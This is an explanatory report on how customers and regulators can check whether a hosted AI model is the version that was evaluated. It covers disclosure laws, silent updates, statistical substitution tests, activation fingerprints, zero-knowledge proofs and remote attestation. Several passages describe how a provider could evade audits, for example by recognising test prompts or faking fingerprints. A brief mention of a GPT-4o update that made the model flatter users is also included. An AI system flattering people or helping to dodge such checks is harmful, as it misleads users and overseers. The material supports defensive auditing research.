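At least three American states have passed laws requiring some publication. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements, and adds mandatory independent safety audits. In California and New York, the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. When they release such a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments,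 the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card.

The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They therefore don't require a provider to publish how often its model leaves asthma out of a claim summary. They also don't require test questions, transcripts or margins of error.

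Both also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's law has the same rule. Neither redaction clause requires a developer to publish a hash of the unredacted version. Publishing one would take almost no effort, and it would let an investigator check four years later that the developer hadn't changed the document.

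## Is the model that was evaluated the one being served?

A published score for a hosted model, such as the testing firm's 95% on claim letters, is useful to the insurer only if its own letters go to the model that the firm tested. To check this, an outsider would need three things:

1. The test report names a snapshot, or fixed version, of the model.
2. The provider's service returns that snapshot's name with each answer.
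3. Something other than the provider's word shows that the named snapshot wrote the answer.

It is hard to confirm that an answer came from the model that was evaluated, because the model name returned with the answer is just text that the provider's software fills in. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only one named the snapshot it had evaluated, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that this was the model being served.

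### Snapshots and aliases

Many providers offer both fixed snapshots of a model and aliases, which are names they can point at a new version. According to tairc's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, an alias brings customers improvements without any change to their software, while a snapshot makes results easier to reproduce but leaves customers to manage each move to a newer model.

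Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months behind deepseek-chat, an alias used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the March 2025 update raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. In September 2025 the alias pointed to three different models in turn. An insurer whose log recorded only "deepseek-chat" that month would need the *Change Log* to work out which model had summarised a particular letter.

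Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users see. The deepseek-chat releases weren't silent by that definition, since DeepSeek announced each with a date and version number. But they show that a test result for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date.

Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer, undated names get redirected to later versions. Abraham and Bucknall seem to make this mistake in one passage, where they give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias.

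### What nine providers disclose

The nine providers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions about them, using public documents and ordinary customer access, and collected more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 of 9 |
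| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents how to fix a request to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, partly |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

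Seven of the nine also run a chatbot for the public, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using.

No second person scored the providers from scratch for the audit, so it's unclear how often two raters would agree. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to them. The total scores are less informative, because they also include points for practices that don't help anyone match a model to its test results, such as giving long notice before retiring a model. OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere came first by percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

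Anthropic is the provider that partly identifies the snapshot it evaluated. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final released version. However, some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest achieved by any of several internal versions, including versions with safeguards removed. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but that score may come from a model that no customer can use.

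The zero for verification depends on a strict standard. Someone who trusts the model name in Anthropic's responses can already find the matching report for Opus 4.7, but Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit for this because an outsider can't check that the name is true. Their result therefore means that no provider offers proof that the model it serves is the one that was evaluated.

### GPT-5 and its system card

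Even a well-documented model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 can be hard to match to its tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports detailed safety results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but developers can't request either model by that name. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page instead lists the alias gpt-5 and the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the system card doesn't say which snapshot produced its results.

According to the card, developers get access to the thinking model, so gpt-5-2025-08-07 is probably gpt-5-thinking or something very close to it. The other model is harder to identify. Its nearest equivalent seems to be gpt-5-chat-latest, which is listed on OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat* page, but a name ending in "latest" doesn't specify a fixed version to compare with the card.

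The matching gets even harder over time because providers retire models. OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 on December 11, 2026, after which its customers can't rerun the tests on it. Sometimes another host keeps a model available longer. For example, Amazon's listed end date for Claude 3 Haiku was 143 days after Anthropic retired the model from its own service in April 2026.

### Why the same weights can behave differently

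The provider can change other parts of the system without changing the weights. The table shows how some of these changes might affect the summary of the burst-pipe letter.

| Component | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider asks for shorter answers | The summary leaves out page three |
| Safety classifier | A stricter filter reacts to medical details | The service blocks the letter |
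| Retrieval | The software selects fewer passages from long documents | The model never receives the line about asthma |
| Routing | A busy service passes the letter to a smaller model | The summary contains more errors |
| Precision | The provider runs a more heavily rounded copy | The model chooses different words |
| Tools | The model can no longer look up the policy | The summary doesn't mention that mould is excluded |

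Precision is a borderline case, because rounding a model's weights produces new weight files, but a provider can do it without changing the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosts: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Only Together AI disclosed the precision of individual models. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it serves the same model.

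Filters differ between hosts too. Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's own service doesn't include. An insurer that read a test run on one service and bought access through the other would be using a somewhat different system.

Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

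Those safeguards made Fable 5 awkward to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when a safeguard flagged a request in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring. Developers who used the model directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to fall back on Opus 4.8.

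The evaluated and served systems can also differ by design from the first day. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran many of its safety tests without the system-level safeguards that protect the public service, to make sure the model was safe enough on its own. It also adjusts those safeguards after launch. The test results therefore probably overstate how often the public service gives harmful answers, but the insurer can't learn from them how often the full service would block a harmless letter.

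### What a host's hash leaves to trust

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that developers publish a new version when they retrain a model, fix its code or update the software it depends on. A tester can record a version's hash beside its score, and a customer can later request exactly that version if it is still available.

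Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that other companies could tie their evaluations to fixed versions and choose not to. That seems right, at least for naming the version that was evaluated. A large provider would have more versions to track, because it changes its filters and routing far more often than a small developer updates a packaged model, but it could publish a hash of its configuration as easily as a hash of its weights.

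It is too strong to say that a tester who records a model's hash can later verify that the served model is identical to the tested one. An insurer that uses a hosted model to summarize letters, for example, can't hash the model's files itself. It has to trust that the host calculated the hash correctly, that the machine answering the request loaded those files, and that no other software altered the letter or the summary. A dishonest host could run a cheaper model and report the old hash. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of the software that is running, is meant to reduce this reliance on the host.

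Replicate's hashes also don't cover every request. Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 popular models that customers call without specifying a version. The company keeps these models up to date with the latest release, so their names work like aliases.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

Customers who can't verify a model directly can still test it and compare the results with the published ones. Statistical tests can sometimes reveal that a model has changed. But Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict such testing.

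Cohere's terms are the most explicit, as they forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Cohere also had the highest percentage score for transparency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, and might apply them to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

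Counting both kinds of clause as restrictions probably overstates the problem for most customers. A competing-products clause seems unlikely to stop an insurer from testing a model on its own claim letters, because the insurer isn't building a rival to Claude or GPT. Such clauses matter more to AI companies and perhaps to researchers who work with them, and these are often the people best able to detect a change. Cohere's wording could affect anyone, so an insurer that uses its models should ask for written permission to test them.

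Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking, so that providers couldn't use their terms to punish testers for it. They suggest that testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial purpose. The last condition could exclude the insurer, which would be testing the model to decide whether to keep paying for it.

### Disclosure rules and quick fixes

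Laws and codes often require new documentation or testing after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how much a model's behaviour has to change first. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- **Capability:** if a model's benchmark scores or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a new dangerous capability, the provider must evaluate it again in full.
- **Drift:** if its answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, the provider must update its documentation.
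- **Component:** if the provider changes a system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or similar part, it must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component trigger would cover many changes that providers can now make unnoticed. It is also the hardest to enforce from outside, because only the provider knows when it has edited a hidden prompt. Outsiders can measure drift, but a provider could keep a model's answers stable on the official prompts while its answers to other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the official prompts regularly or letting approved testers keep some of them secret, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

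There is a good case for letting providers act quickly. If someone finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack, the provider should be able to block it the same day. Publishing exactly what the new filter catches might help the next attacker. Some fixes also make a service more useful. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would refine them after launch to block fewer harmless requests. A full evaluation before each adjustment would have kept the original safeguards in place longer.

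An update to GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it would praise any idea, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days (tianpan.co, 2026). Users were better off because OpenAI could act fast. But the flattering version was also a quick update, released under the same model name, and developers learned about it from user complaints.

Providers could probably make most changes quickly and still disclose them, because the component trigger would let a provider fix a problem first and report it afterwards. If the details were sensitive, the provider could log a hash of them and publish them later, as a testing firm can with private test letters. The capability trigger is harder to meet quickly, since a full evaluation can take weeks. A workable rule would probably have to let an urgent fix go live before the evaluation is finished.

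### Changes since August

Abraham and Bucknall's study came out in August 2026 and relied partly on documents they had read in May. Since then, no provider appears to have added a way for outsiders to verify that the model being served is the one that was evaluated.

Anthropic promises in its current documentation not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. On the same page, it warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. A customer who notices such an effect can't tell from the model name which part changed.

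OpenAI has become less specific in one respect, since its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single snapshot, gpt-6-astra, with no date. The snapshot and its system card use the same name, which makes them easier to match than GPT-5 and its card were. But if OpenAI replaced the model under that name, users could not tell from the name. The system card notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at their launch.

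DeepSeek now serves a different model under a name that contains a version number. On September 10 it retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. It said this was a temporary measure to keep customers' software working. On October 17 it also replaced the model behind the newer name, deepseek-flash, and reported that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, had risen from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek announced both changes, but an insurer that had tested V4 Flash on its claim letters and kept requesting it by name would have been using a model it had never tested.

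## Can an outsider tell which model produced an output?

Hosts can serve a model badly without meaning to. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, compared the services that offer it, using rough statistics on how the model called tools. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's service kept the software from picking the most likely tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and made obvious syntax errors in code, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

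Anthropic took weeks to find the fault, even though it had the weights and the source code. The fault was in the step that picks tokens, so checking the hash of the weights would probably have revealed nothing. An outsider has only the text and whatever else the provider agrees to share.

### Why rerunning the prompt isn't enough

Suppose the insurer uses an open-weight model through a host, so it can also run a trusted copy of its own. It could check the host by putting the same letter through both and comparing the summaries. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, because the software then always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

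Even greedy decoding doesn't always give the same text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt, on the same model and software, produced 80 different outputs. The cause is the same order-dependent rounding that makes training hard to repeat. When a model is serving customers, the order in which the machine adds numbers can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The rounding errors are tiny, but if "kitchen" scores 5.001 and "ceiling" scores 5.000, they can make the model choose "ceiling" instead, which then affects everything it writes afterwards.

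Deterministic kernels can make a model's outputs repeatable on a single type of machine. Kernels are the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic, and deterministic ones add numbers in the same order however busy the machine is. If the insurer and the host use the same model, software and hardware, the insurer can check that their outputs are identical.

Most hosts run models on a different setup from their customers'. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosted services and to their own copies of two small models, using greedy decoding throughout. The hosted and local outputs never matched exactly. A practical check therefore has to tolerate some differences even when the host is honest, and a dishonest host can try to substitute a model whose outputs stay within that tolerance.

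### Statistical tests on text

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, needs only samples of text. The auditor collects several replies to each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy. It scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token, and then calculates

(average similarity within the service's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

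If both sets of outputs come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose the genuine model rates a claim "moderate" 80% of the time and "major" 20% of the time, while a cheaper model gives each rating half the time. The average match between two ratings is 0.68 within the genuine model's set, 0.50 within the cheaper model's set and 0.50 across the two sets, so the result is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To find out whether chance could explain a result that large, the auditor shuffles the two sets together many times and recalculates the result each time.

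The test weakens quickly when a host swaps the model for only some requests. If the host in this example sends 20% of requests to the cheaper model, customers see "moderate" 74% of the time and the result falls to 0.0072, a twenty-fifth of its original value. The drop is this steep because the result shrinks with the square of the substitution rate.

Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. When they replaced 20% of a large model's replies with replies from an 8-bit quantised version, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it usually failed even when every reply came from the quantised version. The team also trained classifiers to tell the original models' text from the quantised models' text, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work by others, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

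If neither a classifier nor a benchmark can distinguish two versions of a model, the insurer may not lose much from the switch. The quantised version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 on the MMLU exam, compared with 78.2 for the original. The scores of some smaller models dropped more. Llama 3 8B fell from about 20 to 15 on a mathematics test, though the scores varied between runs.

For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one reply from the service and usually 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It ranks all of them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to their tokens. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Replies that repeatedly fall near one end suggest a different model.

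Both tests have trouble with honest hosts that use different settings. One host may use a higher temperature, and another may penalise repeated words or add its own system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. Their auditor sends 200 different prompts and uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each reply is. Suppose that at each of 30 positions, the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A genuine reply should contain about three of the unlikely tokens. If it contains nine, its score is

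(9 − 3) / √(30 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 3.7.

The reply is 3.7 standard deviations more surprising than expected. The general formula uses the logarithm of each token's probability, so it also works for a full vocabulary.

A higher temperature makes all of a host's replies more surprising, so the auditor finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero and scores every reply at that temperature. Replies from another model still tend to stand out. The auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold. Mei and colleagues set the thresholds, which ranged from five to eight replies out of 200, by running the genuine models under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

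They tried the method on 26 hosted services that appeared to be honest, judging by what the hosts advertised and a short test of whether the services obeyed the temperature setting. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for 23 of them, and the highest rate was 6.9%. An insurer that audited the service with the highest rate every month would have a better-than-even chance of a false alarm within a year.

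The table shows how often the method detected a host that substituted 10% of requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Replies | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | Short | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | Long | 69% | 93% |
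| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | Long | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Long | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, the method detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and reply type. It did worst when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by its own developer. On long replies, it caught no more than 7% of those cases, even when the host sent a quarter of all requests to the substitute. The same older release was much easier to detect when it came from an outside host, so detection depends on the serving setup as well as the model.

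Mei and colleagues also ran adapted versions of the two older tests on short replies, with thresholds wide enough to cover all the legitimate settings. Neither test detected 10% substitution. Mei and colleagues developed the competing method, but their result fits the weakness that Cai and colleagues found. The substitution audits were also simulations, which is a more important limitation. The genuine replies came from the team's own copy of the model under default settings, and a real host's replies might be harder to tell apart from a substitute's.

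An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU, so most customers of an open-weight model could afford it. But a flag doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Audits flagged one service that openly adds its own system prompt 79% of the time with short replies and 99% of the time with long ones.

### Replay with a shared random seed

The software that picks tokens gets its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. An insurer that knows the seed can work out which token the model should have picked at each step. Karvonen and colleagues use this in their Token-DiFR method.

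Many hosts run vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. It adds a random number to each token's score, or logit, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the text so far is "water damage to the" and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Probability | Logit | Random number from seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ceiling | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
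| bathroom | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With this seed, the model should write "ceiling". Token-DiFR measures how far the token that the host returned falls short of the winner:

δ = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ).

Here ℓ is a token's logit, T is the temperature, g is the token's random number and t is the token that the host returned. δ is 0 if the host returned "ceiling" and 2.8 − 2.1 = 0.7 if it returned "kitchen". "Kitchen" is the more likely word, so a test of the text alone would not flag it. Rounding might explain a δ of 0.01, but 0.7 suggests that the host did something else. The insurer averages δ over many tokens and caps very large values so that a few can't dominate the average.

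In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the same settings. Token-DiFR could distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the full-precision original within 300 tokens, perhaps the length of three summaries. For the hardest of the three models tested, a random batch of 300 tokens from the quantised version scored above a random honest batch 99.9% of the time. With false alarms limited to 1%, near-perfect detection took about 1,000 tokens. Quantising only the model's working memory for earlier text was harder to detect, requiring up to 10,000 tokens.

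The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, an auditor can only measure how surprising the text is on average, and a host can adjust the temperature of a quantised model until the average looks right. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the average-surprise test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

The method adds no work for the host. The insurer can process a finished reply all at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it token by token. But the insurer needs the weights, the seed and the host's exact rules for picking tokens. The team didn't test the method on speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

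No seed is needed at temperature zero. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at that setting to each of five services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the full-precision model's, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra appeared to be using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. As with API-TAIL, a high divergence score was a reason to ask the host what it was running.

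### Activation fingerprints

A host could also send some of the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates on the way to each token. A current model has thousands of them at each position in the text. Sending them all would take too much data, so Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses them into a short fingerprint.

Suppose the four activations are 3, 1, 2 and 0. The host and the insurer use a shared seed to generate the same random weights, say 0.5 each, and the fingerprint is the weighted sum, 3.0. If quantisation changed the third activation from 2 to 1, the fingerprint would be 2.5. Real fingerprints contain several such sums, and the insurer measures the distance between the host's fingerprint and its own.

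Activations reveal small changes that often leave the chosen token the same. Activation-DiFR therefore needed only two tokens to distinguish a 4-bit model from the original almost perfectly, while Token-DiFR needed hundreds. The insurer needs the weights but not the seed that the host used to pick tokens, and the host has to modify its software.

An earlier method, TOPLOC, records the largest activations in the model's last layer and stores them as a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. Its developers reported that it detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC, which uses a single threshold for all models, missed small changes such as quantisation. With a threshold fitted to each model, the same fingerprints detected 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens, so the single threshold seems to have caused the misses.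 Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

A matching fingerprint shows that the text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. A host could have a cheaper model, or even an employee, write the summary. The host could then run the finished text once through the genuine model and send the activations from that run, which would match perfectly.

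Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host has little reason to do this, because running the genuine model costs as much as the host was trying to save. That seems too strong, since they estimate that a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates text. The host could still save money if the substitute were cheap enough. Using Token-DiFR as well would catch the substitution, because it checks how the host picked each token.

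### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that shows someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that works like a hash. It can then send a reply with a proof that the committed model produces that text from the given prompt. The insurer can check the proof on an ordinary computer without the weights.

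Checking is much less work than redoing the calculation, because random tests catch wrong arithmetic. A language model mostly multiplies tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that

```
| 1  2 |     | 5  6 |     | 19  22 |
| 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =  | 43  50 |
```

The insurer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them to combine the columns of the second table: 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and 7 × 1 + 8 × 3 = 31. Multiplying the first table by these gives 85 and 193. Combining the columns of the claimed answer in the same way also gives 85 and 193. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196 instead of 193. For large tables, this check takes far fewer multiplications than calculating the whole product.

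The real systems use more elaborate tests, which also work when the insurer can't see the tables. The random numbers come from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't tailor its errors to those numbers.

These proofs became much faster in 2026. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove that many tokens.

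*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system and compares it with FlashProve. The table combines figures from *Sable* with figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
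| GPU time compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Checks random choice of tokens | No | Yes |

Sable's speed and proof size are for a text of 4,096 tokens. The two GPU-time figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against a standard, highly optimised service, while Solberg measured Sable against its own software.

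Neither system suits the insurer yet. A four-page letter probably has more than 1,024 tokens, so FlashProve couldn't handle it. Sable could, but it is meant for open-weight models because its proofs leak information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

The insurer would also have to check what each proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token of the reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's top choice. If the provider cut the summary off halfway, the proof would still be valid for the shorter text. A Sable proof covers the entire reply, including the rule for when to stop.

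Both systems prove outputs from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding makes exact proofs impractical. That version often writes something different from the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's top choice at 86.3% of positions. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and testers would have to evaluate that version too. The loss of quality may be small, since Solberg's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two common benchmarks.

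In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) instead tries to prove claims about ordinary inference. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, and the proof covers a random sample of steps, allowing for normal rounding. The proof can also cover a hidden system prompt without revealing it, which the other systems aren't designed to do. But at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far, Song has produced proofs at the default strength only for a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, and each took about 100 times as long as generating the reply.

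*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a spot check that needs much less computation. The provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the activations, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The insurer can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but a single check could miss an error outside that path.

### How many replies to check

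The insurer doesn't need to check every reply. Suppose the host substitutes 10% of requests at random, and each check always reveals a substitution. The chance that one random check finds nothing is 0.9, and the chance that 44 checks all find nothing is

0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097,

or just under 1%. The number doesn't depend on how many letters the insurer sends, so 44 checks are enough for 1,000 letters or a million. If the host substitutes only 1% of requests, the insurer needs 459 checks. If the host substitutes 10% but each check catches a substitution only half the time, it needs 90.

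Checking only a sample of replies makes proofs that need a lot of computation more practical. If a provider proved 1% of its replies with FlashProve, the extra GPU time would be somewhat less than the time it already spends processing prompts. But the insurer must choose which replies to check only after it has received them and the provider has committed to how it produced them. If the provider knew the choice in advance, it could use the genuine model for those requests and the cheap one for the rest.

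### When the provider recognises a test

The calculation fails if the provider can tell which requests are tests. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could, for instance, compare each prompt with a list of known benchmark questions, then send matches to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. If it recognised half of the insurer's 44 checks, only the other 22 could reveal the substitution, and the chance of missing it would rise to about 10%. If it recognised all 44, the checks would never detect the substitution.

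A host can recognise some tests more easily than others. Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt several times, which few customers do. Replay at temperature zero has a similar problem, because a host could use the genuine model only for requests with that setting. API-TAIL needs only one reply to each prompt and works on ordinary conversations, so the insurer could run it on claim letters it was sending anyway.

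Real letters are probably the best defence, since the provider can't treat them as tests without treating all the insurer's traffic the same way. They should also go through the insurer's usual account. If an auditor used its own account, it might get the genuine model every time while the insurer got the substitute, and neither would notice.

### Who can hold a closed model's weights?

API-TAIL, Token-DiFR and activation fingerprints all require a trusted copy of the model. Customers can't get one for a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

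The provider has a copy of the model and can replay a sample of its own traffic. This could catch honest mistakes, perhaps including the bug that Anthropic missed for weeks. But a customer who suspects the provider of cheating gains little from a check the provider runs itself.

An independent auditor or a government institute could hold the weights instead. The provider would have to trust it to protect them from theft. To replay the insurer's request, the holder would also need the seed, any hidden system prompt and the policyholder's letter, which contains the child's health information.

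With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody outside the company needs the weights. A tester could ask for proofs while evaluating the model and print the commitment in its report. The insurer could then check the replies it receives against the same commitment. This would link the evaluated model to the served one, which no major provider offers today. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. However, Anthropic describes FlashProve as a research prototype, and according to Ticong, the company hasn't announced any plan to use it for Claude.

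Until a provider offers such proofs, customers of closed models can only compare text. If the insurer buys access through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's replies with those from the developer's own service. It can also save a large sample of replies when it first tests a model and repeat the prompts later. A clear difference would suggest that something had changed, but it wouldn't show what, or whether the model was the advertised one to begin with.

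## What can secure hardware add?

The processor that runs a model can also supply evidence of what it is running. Some processors can isolate a program in a trusted execution environment, which protects it from everyone with access to the machine, including the operator. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator never gets. It can also sign a report of the software that started in the environment. An insurer can check this report over the internet before it sends a letter, a process called remote attestation.

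Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs.

### How remote attestation works

1. As the environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and combines the hashes into one value, the measurement.
2. The insurer sends a random number that it has never used before.
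3. The software in the environment makes a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the insurer's random number and the new public key.
4. The insurer checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's maker.
5. It compares the measurement with a published value for software that it is willing to trust, and checks that the random number is its own.
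6. If everything matches, it encrypts the letter with the new public key and sends it.

Without the random number, the provider could save a report made while it ran the right software and resend it after switching to other software. Without the public key, it could forward a genuine report from one machine and read the letter on another.

The measurement describes the software when it starts. If an attacker exploits a bug in it an hour later, the measurement stays the same.

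### Putting the weights in the report

A valid report doesn't necessarily identify the model. The measurement can be a hash chain like the one in a simple log. This example uses the same toy hash function as the log examples.

| Component | Value | Measurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 20 | 20 |
| Operating system | 31 | 70 |
| Serving program | 44 | 29 |
| Weights | 9 | 10 |

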